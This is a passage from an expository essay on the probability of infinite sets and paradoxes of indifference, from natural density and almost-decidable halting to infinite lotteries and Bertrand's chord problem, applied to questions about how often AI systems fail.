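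Cai and colleagues prove the 1/2 result more simply and extend it to any finite number of orders at once. Each order ranks the strings by importance, priority or relevance, and they consider several because different users or evaluators may rank the same outputs differently. If the generator can make random choices and the adversary must fix its sequence without reacting to them, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for all the orders at once.

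A density result can still hold when the language is listed in a different order, provided the possible orders are named beforehand. But if the generator has left infinitely many strings to the adversary, someone who chooses the order afterwards can always list the language so that the generator's share of it is zero.

Limiting density is also a poor way to measure whether a generator covers the most important strings. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, explain lower density by saying that the first hundred strings matter a great deal and a block of a hundred much further down matters less. But neither block affects the limit. A generator could miss the billion most important strings and still have a lower density of 1/2. Anyone who cares about the top of the ranking would need a guarantee for a finite part of it, or weights that decrease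 down the list.

The 2026 paper is mainly about a stricter measure, *lower Banach density*, which requires a good share in every sufficiently long stretch of the list, wherever it begins. Removing the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k, from the whole numbers leaves a set with density 1, because the gaps are so far apart. But the gaps also get longer without limit, so the set's lower Banach density is 0. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some lists of candidate languages, every successful generator has a lower Banach density of 0, although a lower density of 1/2 is always possible. So whether a generator must leave large gaps to avoid mistakes depends on which density one uses, even with the same languages in the same order.

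### Programs that fall off the tape

A theorem about the halting problem shows how much "most programs" can depend on details that normally don't matter. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove that an algorithm can do it quickly for almost all of them.

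The programs run on a Turing machine with n internal states, whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The head starts at the left end of the tape, which is infinite to the right. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, the program specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and whether to halt or which state to enter next. There are 2n such combinations and 4(n + 1) possible instructions for each, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states. The density of a set of programs is the limit, as n grows, of the fraction of n-state programs that belong to it.

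The proof starts from the fact that half of all programs move the head left in their first step. Since the head starts at the left end of the tape, it falls off and the computation stops. The other programs move the head right. When n is large, nearly all of them then enter a state that they have not been in before, and the instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right. As long as no state repeats, the head therefore follows a random walk. George Pólya proved that such a walk on a track with only one end falls off that end with probability 1.

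For a large enough number of steps k, the random walk falls off the tape within k steps with a probability of at least 99.9%. For a large enough n, fewer than 0.1% of n-state programs halt or repeat a state within those k steps. At least 99.8% of n-state programs therefore fall off the tape before halting or repeating a state, and the same reasoning works for any percentage below 100. The algorithm runs a program for n steps. It answers if the program has halted or fallen off by then without repeating a state, and otherwise gives no answer.

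This argument does not involve the programs that make the halting problem hard. It also requires a tape with an edge, so it does not work for the two-way infinite tape used in many textbooks, or for a model in which the head stays put when it tries to move off the end. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory and leave the other models as an open question. For every kind of Turing machine, they can prove only that an algorithm decides some positive share of cases, because about 13.5% of programs (1/e²) contain no instruction that leads to the halt state and so obviously never halt.

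Even on the one-way tape, the share of programs that halt depends on a convention. Almost all of them halt if falling off the tape counts as halting, and almost none do otherwise. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about ordinary programming languages like C++. It usually doesn't matter whether a text with a syntax error counts as a program that does nothing or as no program at all. But such texts vastly outnumber correct programs, so if they count, almost every program does nothing.

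When programs are counted as bit strings, the share that halt depends on the machine that runs them. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* compares two kinds of universal machine. The share of N-bit programs that halt stays positive on an ordinary machine but tends to zero on a self-delimiting one, because by Kraft's inequality only a vanishing share of long strings are complete programs. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) treats a case where the halting share has no limit. It concerns optimal machines, whose shortest descriptions are at most a constant longer than those of any other machine.

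The difference extends well beyond halting. For any program, there is a machine that ignores its input and runs that program. If an ordinary universal machine can imitate that machine with a c-bit interpreter, every string that begins with the interpreter produces the same behaviour, so at least 2^-c of the strings of each length from c bits up produce it. No behaviour that a program can produce is therefore vanishingly rare on an ordinary universal machine, whereas every behaviour except falling off the tape is vanishingly rare on Hamkins and Miasnikov's machine.

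A claim that most programs are dangerous, or that most are harmless, therefore has no definite meaning until one specifies the machine and the way of counting. Even then, the answer may well be about useless programs that the formalism allows. Almost every program is harmless under Hamkins and Miasnikov's count, but that is no reason to worry less about AI. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls sets of density 0 "negligible", which is misleading here because the programs that people would want to run can easily form such a set.

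One could look only at highly capable programs and ask what share of them are dangerous. If capable programs have density 0, this share can't be found by dividing densities, because programs that are both capable and dangerous also have density 0 and the ratio is 0/0. Instead, one could take the share of dangerous programs among the capable ones at each size and see whether it has a limit, much as Kleinberg and Wei take the density of one language inside another. Such a limit may exist, but the results for all programs don't determine its value, and listing the capable programs in a different order can change it.

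### Repeated deployments

Deployments happen one after another, so a limit of shares looks more natural for them than for programs. In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises defined the probability of an outcome as the limit of its relative frequency in an infinite sequence of trials, which he called a *collective*. A collective must also be irregular, meaning that the limit stays the same if we pick out some of the trials by a rule that doesn't use their own outcomes. If a service did harm in exactly every thousandth deployment, the limiting frequency of harm would be 1/1,000, but the deployments would not form a collective, because anyone could pick out the harmful ones by counting.

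No service will run forever. One response, finite frequentism, identifies the probability of harm with the share of harmful outcomes among the deployments that actually take place. Hájek (2010) gives fifteen arguments against this view in *Mises redux-redux*. One difficulty is that a model used only once would have a probability of harm of either 0 or 1, and a model used three times could not have a probability of 1/1,000.

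Hypothetical frequentism instead defines probability using an imaginary infinite sequence. On this view, the probability of harm is 1/1,000 if the share of harmful deployments would tend to 1/1,000 in an infinite sequence of deployments. Hájek gives another fifteen arguments against this version, and several apply with some force to deployed models.

One problem is that it is unclear what the imaginary sequence would be like. A world in which a company runs the same model forever would differ from ours in its users, its hardware and probably its laws of physics. There may be no fact about how often the model would do harm in that world, and if there is one, it is hard to see why it should matter for next week's deployments.

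Another problem is that the limit could have the wrong value. A fair coin could land heads every time, which would make the limit 1 instead of 1/2. That sequence has probability zero, but so does every other infinite sequence of tosses. Frequentists can reply that, by the law of large numbers, the share of heads in independent fair tosses tends to 1/2 with probability 1. But that reply uses the notion of probability that the infinite sequence was supposed to define.

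A limiting frequency can also depend on the order of the trials. Imagine a service with two data centres that handle different kinds of customers. One has a limiting frequency of harm of 1 in 1,000 and the other of 3 in 1,000. If we list their deployments alternately, the overall frequency is 2 in 1,000. If we list two from the safer centre for each one from the other, it is about 1.67 in 1,000, even though both lists contain the same deployments. In practice, each centre's share of traffic would determine the overall frequency, but an infinite set of deployments has no such shares until someone puts it in order. Von Mises's irregularity condition cannot be used to choose between the lists because neither meets it. Picking every second entry from the first list, or every third from the second, isolates one of the centres and changes the limit.

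Hájek considered a repair that gives the sequence a "hyperfinite" length, an infinite number that obeys the ordinary rules for finite ones. He found that it avoids several of the problems but has serious ones of its own. Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an account of what probabilities are.

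Steeger defends a more modest use of the limits, based on John Norton's distinction between idealizations and approximations. An idealization is a separate, imaginary system that resembles the real one in some respects, while an approximation is an inexact description of the real system. Steeger argues that Hájek's objections are excellent reasons not to treat hypothetical frequencies as idealizations, but give no reason against using them as approximations.

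Engineers already seem to use failure rates this way. Suppose each deployment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. In a million deployments, the number of harmful ones will then lie between about 938 and 1,062 roughly 95% of the time. The 0.1% figure is slightly inexact for such a run, but nobody has to imagine an infinite one to use it. The approximation is only as good as the assumptions that deployments are independent and the chance of harm is constant.

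The overall rate of harm across deployments can fail to approach any limit. Suppose a developer alternates between a faulty version of a model, which does harm in 1% of deployments, and a repaired version that does none. If each period contains ten times as many deployments as the one before, the overall rate swings between about 0.09% and 0.91% for as long as the pattern continues. The arithmetic is the same as for the share of whole numbers with an odd number of digits. A user in any one period would still face a definite rate of either 1% or zero.

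## Probability without countable additivity

Natural density violates countable additivity, but Bruno de Finetti thought the axiom was wrong. His theory, as Wenmackers describes it, keeps Kolmogorov's first three axioms, drops the fourth and assigns a probability to every set of outcomes. In a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number, each ticket then has probability 0, as does every finite set of tickets, and the full set of tickets has probability 1. This is not a contradiction, because the rules only let us add finitely many zeros.

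### De Finetti's case

De Finetti held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, and that rationality requires only that these be coherent. He saw no reason in principle why someone shouldn't spread belief evenly over a countably infinite list of possibilities. Countable additivity rules this out, so everyone must favour some finite part of the list, even if they know of no reason to.

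De Finetti also argued that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop. Its defenders accept that every point between 0 and 1 can have probability 0, because the points are uncountable. But if they reject the same assignment for a countable set because zeros can't add up to one, that objection should apply to uncountable sets too, and then nobody could have a uniform probability on an interval. He concluded that finite additivity was the natural place to stop.

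Colin Howson reviewed these arguments and called the case against countable additivity "unanswerable", but Jaynes thought that talk of finite additivity was a devious way of saying that infinitely many zeros can add up to one. The law of large numbers for infinite sequences of tosses depends on countable additivity, so frequentists who appeal to that law can't also give up the axiom. Statements about long finite runs can still be proved without it, because their proofs add up only finitely many probabilities.

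### Giving every set a value

Many sets have no natural density, so de Finetti's theory needs a way to extend density to them. Mathematicians have two standard tools for this.

A *Banach limit* is a rule T that gives a value to every bounded sequence of numbers, even if it doesn't converge. Schirokauer and Kadane list its main properties in *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*. T agrees with the ordinary limit where there is one, and deleting the first term of a sequence doesn't change the sequence's value. T is also linear, so the value of a sum of two sequences is the sum of their values. These properties determine the value of 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Deleting the first term gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must have the same value. The two sequences add up to 1, 1, 1, …, which has value 1, so each has value 1/2.

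We extend density to every set A of natural numbers by applying T to the sequence whose nth term is the fraction of the first n numbers that are in A. The resulting values are finitely additive because T is linear, and any set that has a natural density keeps it.

The other tool is a *free ultrafilter*, which sorts all sets of whole numbers into large and small ones. For any set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and finite sets are small. Sleziak and Ziman (2013), in *Range of density measures*, use ultrafilters to define limits. The shares of A all lie between 0 and 1, so we cut that interval in half. The share falls in one of the halves for a large set of n, and we keep that half. We then cut it in half and choose again in the same way, and so on. The pieces shrink to a single number,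 which is the value of A.

Ultrafilter limits and Banach limits can disagree. The share of prompts with an even number of tokens is 1 at length 0, 0 at length 1, 1 at length 2, and so on. Every Banach limit of this sequence is 1/2, but an ultrafilter limit is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the even or the odd lengths count as large.

Nobody can write down a complete example of either tool. The proofs that they exist use the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain infinite selections are possible without giving a method for making them. In *Using Finitely Additive Probability*, Kadane and O'Hagan (1995) thought a uniform distribution on the whole numbers would be interesting and potentially useful, and gave a condition for extending a partial assignment of probabilities to all sets. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, questions the practical relevance of their solution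 because he proves that no such measure can be constructed. His objection matters for sets without a density, since their values depend on an object that nobody can specify, but it doesn't affect the share of even numbers, which density already fixes.

### Reporting an interval

For such sets, one can report the range of values that different extensions give. If A contains a set with density 0.3 and lies inside a set with density 0.6, every extension must give A at least 0.3 and at most 0.6. Sleziak and Ziman prove that extensions can give A any value from the highest density of any set inside A to the lowest density of any set containing A.

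The range can be wide. Let A be the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, whose share keeps swinging between 1/11 and 10/11. Suppose a set B inside A has density d. B has no members from 1,000 to 9,999, so its share up to 9,999 is about a tenth of its share up to 999, and the same happens at every later gap. Both shares must approach d, so d must be 0. The same reasoning applies to the numbers with an even number of digits, so no set containing A has density below 1. The range for A is therefore everything from 0 to 1.

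Sleziak and Ziman also show how an extension can give a value outside the range in which the ordinary share swings. Suppose each number k has a weight of k, rather than all numbers counting equally. This weighted share tends to a limit exactly when the ordinary share does, and the limits are equal. But the weighted share of numbers with an odd number of digits swings between 1/101 and 100/101, and ultrafilters can give either end as the set's value. With a weight of 1/k, the numbers of each length have about the same total weight, and the share tends to 1/2. So people could defend 1/101, 1/2 and 100/101 for this set while agreeing on every set that has a natural density.

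| Set | Share along the list | Values that extensions of density allow |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Tends to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Numbers with an odd number of digits | Swings between 1/11 and 10/11 | 0 to 1 |
| Even numbers with an odd number of digits | Swings between about 1/22 and 5/11 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Prompts with an even number of tokens, listed by length (50,000 possible tokens) | Swings between 0.00002 and 0.99998 | 0 to 1 |

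Wenmackers suggests measuring how pathological a set is by the width of its interval. By that measure, the set of prompts with an even number of tokens is as pathological as possible, although anyone can check whether a prompt belongs to it by counting the tokens.

These ranges also assume that "uniform" means agreeing with density. As *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) points out, uniformity has only one sense on a finite set but several on the whole numbers. Schirokauer and Kadane compare three:

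- The probability agrees with natural density wherever density exists.
- The probability of a set stays the same if we shift all its members by 1.
- For every m, the numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by m have probability 1/m.

They prove that each condition implies the next but not the reverse. One of their examples is the set 1, 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, ..., which contains the n consecutive numbers starting from each square n². It has density 1/2, but shift-invariant probabilities can give it any value from 0 to 1. Its runs of consecutive numbers and the gaps between them keep getting longer, so the set's share of a long block of numbers can be 1 or 0, depending on where the block lies. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) instead looks for a stricter notion of uniformity that would fix the values of more sets. It starts from the fact that a uniform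 probability on a finite set is still uniform after we condition on a subset.

None of this removes the dependence on order, since we can extend the density for a rearranged list just as easily.

### Two fair draws

Suppose Ann and Ben each draw a whole number from their own fair lottery, and the draws are independent. Ann looks at her number, which is 17. Only 17 of Ben's tickets have numbers no larger than hers, and those tickets together have probability 0. So Ben's number is larger with probability 1. Ann would have reached the same conclusion whatever number she had drawn. If Ben looks at his number, he'll be just as sure that Ann's is larger.

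A tie has probability 0, because equal numbers leave the same remainder when divided by any m, and two numbers do that with probability 1/m, which is as small as we like for large m. So before anyone looks, Ben's number is larger with probability 1/2, by symmetry. But Ann knows that as soon as she looks at her own number, she will raise this probability to 1.

Independence doesn't determine the probability that Ben's number is larger than Ann's. It gives the probability that Ann's number is in one set and Ben's in another, but we can't build that event out of finitely many such combinations. Averaging over Ann's possible numbers gives 1, averaging over Ben's gives 0, and symmetry alone gives 1/2.

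De Finetti called the property that fails here *conglomerability*. A partition divides the possibilities into non-overlapping cells, such as "Ann has 1", "Ann has 2" and so on. A probability is conglomerable in a partition if the probability of every event lies between the lowest and highest of its conditional probabilities given the cells. Here all the conditional probabilities are 1 and the unconditional probability is 1/2. A countably additive probability is conglomerable in every countable partition, because the unconditional probability is then a weighted average of the conditional ones.

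A single draw can produce the same effect. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) discusses partitions of the whole numbers in which each cell has one odd number and two even ones, such as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on. If the lottery is fair within each cell, the winning number is even with probability 2/3 given any cell, but 1/2 overall. If each cell instead has h odd numbers and k even ones, the probability of an even number given any cell is k/(h + k).

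We can do the same with prompts. If a model answers infinitely many prompts harmfully and infinitely many safely, we can sort them all into groups of one harmful and 99 safe, or into groups of 99 harmful and one safe. Someone who puts the failure rate at 50% knows in advance that learning which group a randomly drawn prompt belongs to will move her estimate to 1% under the first sorting and to 99% under the second.

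### The bets

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states the standard complaint that failures of conglomerability permit a *Dutch book*, a collection of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Here is one for Ann:

1. Before the draw, she buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if Ben's number is not larger than hers. With a probability of 1/2, this is a fair price.
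2. For every n, she also agrees that if her own number turns out to be n, she will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ben's number is larger. Given n, she is certain to win, so this looks like a bargain.

Ann has exactly one number, so exactly one of the conditional agreements takes effect. She spends $1.49 and collects $1, because exactly one of her two tickets pays. She loses 49 cents whatever happens.

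De Finetti answered that rationality rules out a sure loss only from finitely many bets. If the bookmaker makes the conditional offer only for numbers up to a million, Ann may draw a larger number and be left with only her 50-cent ticket, which could win. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* checks the example with odd and even numbers and finds that no finite combination of bets guarantees a loss. It concludes that non-conglomerability shouldn't be ruled out in advance. De Finetti's answer seems weaker here than in general, because the bookmaker can make infinitely many offers in one sentence ("whatever your number is, I'll sell you the ticket for 99 cents") and only one ever has to be carried out.

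A better reply to the argument is that requiring conglomerability in every partition would also rule out much of ordinary probability theory. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane have shown that countably additive probabilities can also fail to be conglomerable in uncountable partitions, if conditional probabilities have to follow the same rules that de Finetti used. Defenders of countable additivity could require conglomerability only in countable partitions, but then they would have to answer de Finetti's original question of why they stop there.

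One can also accept the oddities for the sake of a more flexible theory. Schirokauer and Kadane find that flexibility "intuitive and natural", and mention two more oddities, "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" and "paying not to see data". Ann's case illustrates both. She knows that looking at her number will convince her that Ben's is larger, whatever she sees. Once she has bought the 50-cent ticket, she also knows that looking will lead her to buy the other one and guarantee her loss, so she should be willing to pay not to look.

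The bets work because any number Ann can name is almost certainly smaller than Ben's. This matters for fractions of all prompts because, in the same way, a prompt drawn fairly from all prompts would almost certainly be longer than any context limit anyone has set or will set.

### Putting a token in front

Giving up countable additivity does make some symmetries possible. Giuseppe Vitali proved that no countably additive probability on all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 always gives equal probabilities to sets that can be moved exactly onto each other. *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012), which covers de Finetti's exchange with the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, notes that the theorem excludes only countably additive probabilities.

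Other symmetries are impossible even with finite additivity. A plausible requirement for a uniform measure μ on prompts is that adding a token at the front of a random prompt should make no difference. For every set A of prompts and every token a, this means

μ({p : ap is in A}) = μ(A),

where ap is the prompt p with a put in front. Now let A be the set of prompts that start with a. Every prompt falls in A once we put a in front, so the left side is the measure of all prompts, which is 1. The prompts that start with a therefore have measure 1. The same argument with another token b shows that the prompts that start with b have measure 1 too. No prompt starts with both, so the two sets together have measure 2, which is more than the whole.

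This proof adds only two probabilities, so weakening the additivity axiom for infinite collections can't help. The problem doesn't arise for whole numbers because there is only one way to add 1. Adding 1 to any whole number gives a number in {2, 3, 4, …}, so that set must have probability 1. This is possible because the set leaves out only the number 1, which can have probability 0.

Mathematicians call a system of operations *amenable* if there is a finitely additive probability on the system itself that none of the operations change. Repeatedly adding 1 is amenable, but adding tokens to the front of strings is not amenable if there are at least two tokens.

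We could more modestly require that putting a token a in front of every prompt in a set A divides the set's measure by V, the number of tokens, so that prompts starting with a have measure 1/V. One way to construct such a measure is to take the share of A among the prompts of each exact length, counted equally, and apply a Banach limit to the sequence of shares. Putting a in front of every member of A moves each share one place along the sequence and divides it by V, and the move doesn't change the Banach limit. But this measure gives every first token equal weight, so like the uniform distribution on prompts of a fixed length, it puts most of its weight on gibberish.

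### Infinitesimal chances

Each ticket could have an infinitesimal probability instead of probability 0, meaning one greater than zero but less than 1/n for every positive whole number n. De Finetti told Fréchet that infinitesimals were compatible with his approach. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers developed a full theory of infinitesimal probabilities in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011). "Non-Archimedean" describes number systems that contain infinitesimals.

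The theory uses an infinite number α as the size of the set of whole numbers. Each ticket has probability 1/α, and any k tickets have probability k/α. All the tickets together have probability α/α, or 1, so the probabilities of the single tickets add up to the probability of the whole. Ordinary infinite sums need not exist for these numbers, and the theory replaces countable additivity with a rule based on a different kind of limit. For infinitely many fair coin tosses, the probability that the first n results match a given sequence is 2^-n, as in the standard theory.

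Only impossible events have probability 0, so we can also calculate fractions within finite sets. If people send N prompts and k of them get harmful answers, the share is (k/α)/(N/α) = k/N. Under finite additivity, dividing the two probabilities would give 0/0. But counting the prompts also gives k/N, without a theory of infinite sets.

For infinite sets, the theory is about as ambiguous as finite additivity, because the limit depends on an ultrafilter and on which finite sets it runs through. According to Wenmackers, the probability of an even number is 1/2 if the limit runs through lotteries with an even number of tickets, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if it runs through lotteries with an odd number. Rounding off the infinitesimal part always gives a finitely additive probability, so sets without a density can still get very different values depending on these choices.

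The theory also loses some symmetry. Adding 1 to every whole number turns the full set, which has probability 1, into {2, 3, 4, …}, which has probability 1 − 1/α. Wenmackers mentions the philosopher Alexander Pruss's criticism that the theory is incompatible with certain invariances.

The bookmaker can also still offer Ann the same tickets at the same prices. Before she looks at her number, the probability that Ben's is larger is 1/2 − 1/(2α), if we take the limit over pairs of numbers up to 1, 2, 3 and so on. If she then sees that she has 17, the probability rises to 1 − 17/α, which exceeds 0.99.

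### Chances that do not add

In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, Norton (2018) thinks that both de Finetti and the defenders of infinitesimals keep too much of probability theory. He shows that his requirement about renumbering the tickets conflicts even with finite additivity.

We can split the numbered tickets into four sets: 1, 5, 9, …; 2, 6, 10, …; 3, 7, 11, …; and 4, 8, 12, …. Renumbering can exchange any two of these sets, so they all have the same chance. The union of the last three sets is also countably infinite, so renumbering can exchange it with the first set. That union therefore has the same chance as each of the sets in it. If chances were additive, each set's chance would have to be 0, but the four chances would also have to add up to 1, because the sets together contain every ticket.

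Norton therefore replaces probabilities with a scale. Finite sets are at the bottom, ranked by how many tickets they contain, and sets that leave out finitely many tickets are at the top, ranked by how few they leave out. All other sets are in between and are "as likely as not". Norton's rule is to expect outcomes at the top of the scale and not to expect outcomes at the bottom. In some physical versions of the lottery, finite sets also have ordinary ratios, so if the winner is one of ten particular tickets, the chance that it is among a given three of them is 3/10. Norton remarks that this reverses de Finetti's theory, in which additivity is trivial for finite sets but not for infinite ones.

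The philosopher Paul Bartha thinks giving up finite additivity goes too far, as do Wenmackers and Horsten. Norton answers that any probability measure has to favour some way of numbering the tickets, so it describes a different lottery. He also rejects Jaynes's demand for an ordered limit, because cosmologists face infinite collections of "pocket universes" that have no preferred order. *Comparative infinite lottery logic* (2020) replies that his negative results depend on how he treats chance. One could instead only compare sets, so that adding a ticket to the odd numbers makes the set more likely to contain the winner. This draws finer distinctions, but it still gives no ratio between the odd and the even numbers.

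Norton's position is the most consistent one for someone who treats all prompts alike and refuses to choose an order for them, but it gives that person no numbers to calculate with. Failure is "as likely as not" both for a model that fails only on prompts beginning with a particular 20-token phrase and for a model that fails on all other prompts.

### Sets of measures

In *imprecise probability*, we keep every measure that meets stated conditions, rather than choosing one, and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. The intervals in the table above are an example, where the condition is that the measure agrees with natural density.

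Researchers disagree about whether the measures must be conglomerable. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* traces the disagreement to two founders of the field. Peter Williams followed de Finetti and did not require conglomerability, so his theory allows the fair lottery on the whole numbers. Peter Walley required it, so his theory of conditional probabilities excludes the lottery.

With imprecise probabilities, we can't always say which of two bets is better. If the probability of a harmful answer is the whole interval from 0 to 1, no odds on it are clearly good or bad. We get this interval for any model with infinitely many harmful and infinitely many safe prompts if we admit the densities from all possible orderings of the prompts. The interval is no more informative than Norton's "as likely as not".

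Narrower conditions can give a useful answer. Suppose every admitted measure puts at least 90% of its weight on prompts of at most 1,000 tokens, and gives the model a failure rate between 1% and 2% on those. Then the overall failure rate is between 0.9% and 11.8%, even if we know nothing about longer prompts. A company could support the first condition with records of the prompts its users send, and the second by testing the model on a sample of the short ones.

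## Bertrand's paradox and the choice of description

Unlike the infinite lottery, a uniform draw from a line segment satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, including countable additivity. Each part of the segment has a probability equal to its share of the length. But we can usually describe a continuous range of possibilities by several different quantities, and a distribution that is uniform in one is usually not uniform in the others. The standard example is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s.

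### Three answers for a random chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle and pick a chord at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

Let the circle have radius 1. Each side of the triangle is then at distance 1/2 from the centre, and chords get shorter as they get further out. So a chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance from the centre is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three ways to find the probability:

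- *Random endpoints.* Pick both ends of the chord uniformly along the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the chord's first end. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its second end is on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- *Random distance.* Pick a radius uniformly by direction, then a point uniformly along that radius, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
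- *Random midpoint.* Pick a point uniformly by area inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The points closer than 1/2 to the centre fill a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three methods treat every direction alike. They differ only in how they distribute the chord's distance r from the centre, and each is uniform in a different function of r.

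| Method | What is uniform, apart from direction | Share of chords closer than r | Longer than a side | Further out than 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | The angle between the chord and the radius at its end, whose sine is r | (2/π) arcsin r | 1/3 | 29% |
| Random distance | r | r | 1/2 | 10% |
| Random midpoint | r² | r² | 1/4 | 19% |

Many more answers are possible. A distribution uniform in r^q, for any positive q, gives (1/2)^q, which is 93% for q = 0.1 and 0.1% for q = 10. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. According to the paper, the principle requires only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle. The result is a paradox only if we expect the principle to pick out a single distribution.

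### Jaynes's symmetries

Jaynes did expect a single answer. His argument in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) runs roughly as follows:

1. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position.
2. The answer can't depend on anything that the question leaves open.
3. So the distribution of chords must stay the same when we rotate, rescale or move the circle.
4. Only one distribution does so, and it gives 1/2.

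Step 4 contains the main argument. Rotation implies that the probability density of the chord's midpoint depends only on its distance from the centre. Scaling requires the chords that cross a smaller circle with the same centre to be distributed inside it as all chords are in the large circle. Choosing endpoints at random fails this test. It makes 33% of chords long in the large circle, but of the chords that also cross a circle with half the radius, 48% are long by that circle's standard. The distributions that pass have a midpoint density of q r^(q−2)/(2π) for some positive q, so the share of chords closer than r to the centre is r^q. Rotation and scaling together therefore still allow every answer strictly between 0 and 1.

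Jaynes fixed q by requiring that the circle's position not matter. He imagined throwing long straws from far away at a circle on the floor, so that the chords would have the same distribution wherever the circle was drawn. We can check this with a small ring that has a tenth of the large circle's radius. With random midpoints (q = 2), 1% of chords cross the ring if it lies at the centre, and about 6.4% if it lies halfway to the edge. With random distances (q = 1), 10% cross it wherever it lies inside the circle. Jaynes also threw real straws, and the chords they produced agreed with the q = 1 distribution.

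### The same symmetries with darts and spinners

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's symmetries don't lead to a unique answer, because step 4 depends on what stays in place when the circle moves. Many writers who rejected Jaynes's approach had still accepted that they give a unique answer.

When someone throws a straw, its line stays fixed if the circle moves, but the chord gets a new midpoint. Drory instead imagines impaling each straw on a dart. The thrower aims the dart at the floor and then turns the straw until the dart marks the middle of the chord. If the circle moves, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes. Invariance under movement of the circle now requires the darts to have the same density everywhere, so q equals 2 and the answer is 1/4.

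He gets a probability of 1/3 with a spinning needle. An experimenter at the centre of the circle spins the needle, walks in the direction it shows until she reaches the circumference, spins again, and draws a line in the new direction. Scaling the circle doesn't change the angles, and she has to know where the circle is before she can start, so scaling the circle or moving it doesn't constrain the distribution. Only the direction she faces at each spin is left open, and if that makes no difference, both angles must be uniform.

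Drory concludes that Jaynes had the logical order backwards, and this seems right. Jaynes derived his equations from the throwing of straws, so an experiment with straws was almost certain to agree with them. Drory also describes an experiment with falling sticks that gives 1/3. Both experiments select chords directly, whereas darts and needles select points. Selecting chords directly is therefore not enough to justify preferring straws.

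Nicholas Shackel had already objected in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007) that Jaynes replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one about straws. Shackel also rejects treating the methods themselves as equally likely. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 36%, but there are infinitely many methods, and averaging over them requires weights. The same difficulty arose in averaging over universal machines. Shackel concludes that nobody has resolved the paradox and that it still counts against the principle of indifference.

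One of Shackel's objections is weaker. He rejects the random-midpoint method because the centre of the circle is the midpoint of every diameter, so it doesn't determine a single chord. Drory avoids this problem by excluding diameters, which leaves the three answers unchanged because all three methods give diameters probability zero.

### Variables that explain other variables

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed in 2009 that we apply the principle of indifference only to explanatorily basic variables. If one quantity explains another, we should spread our belief evenly over the values of the first.

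Suppose a car covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, so its average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. If we are indifferent about the time, the trip took less than an hour and a half with probability 1/2. If we are indifferent about the speed, the probability is 2/3. The speed explains how long the trip took, so Huemer's rule gives 2/3. But the pace in minutes per mile seems to explain the time just as well, and indifference about pace gives 1/2 again.

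An old puzzle about wine and water is harder for the rule. A mixture contains between a third and three times as much wine as water. The probability that it contains no more than twice as much wine as water is 5/8 if the ratio of wine to water is uniformly distributed, and 15/16 if the ratio of water to wine is. Neither ratio explains the other. How somebody made the mixture explains both, but the puzzle doesn't include that information.

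Similarly, the endpoints, midpoint and distance from the centre of Bertrand's chord are all features of the same line, and we can't say that any of them is more basic until we know how the chord was produced. So Huemer's rule is plausible, but to apply it we usually need to know what process produced the outcome.

The rule would count against spreading belief evenly over a neural network's behaviours, because the network's weights explain its outputs. It would allow indifference about goals only if goals are real parts of a system that explain what it does, a view called goal realism. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* goes further and rejects the principle of indifference as invalid in general. The random initial weights, the data and the training procedure in turn explain a trained network's weights. Programmers choose the distribution of the initial weights, so no principle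 of indifference is needed to supply it.

### Asking for the process

Bertrand himself apparently thought his question was incomplete, which Drory describes as probably the most common response. Louis Marinoff gave the classic defence in 1994. On this view, "at random" covers several different problems, and each has a definite answer once we specify how to pick the chord.

Shackel replies that this changes the subject, because the principle of indifference was supposed to provide probabilities for people who don't know the process. Telling them to find out first doesn't defend the principle. This is a good objection to keeping the principle as a general rule, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what fraction of a particular person's chords are long. Most questions about AI safety are practical in this way, because developers produce AI systems by particular methods that other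 people can study.

### One set of functions, many fractions

The same ambiguity arises in the simplest possible network, which multiplies its input by a single weight:

f(x) = wx, with w between 0 and 1.

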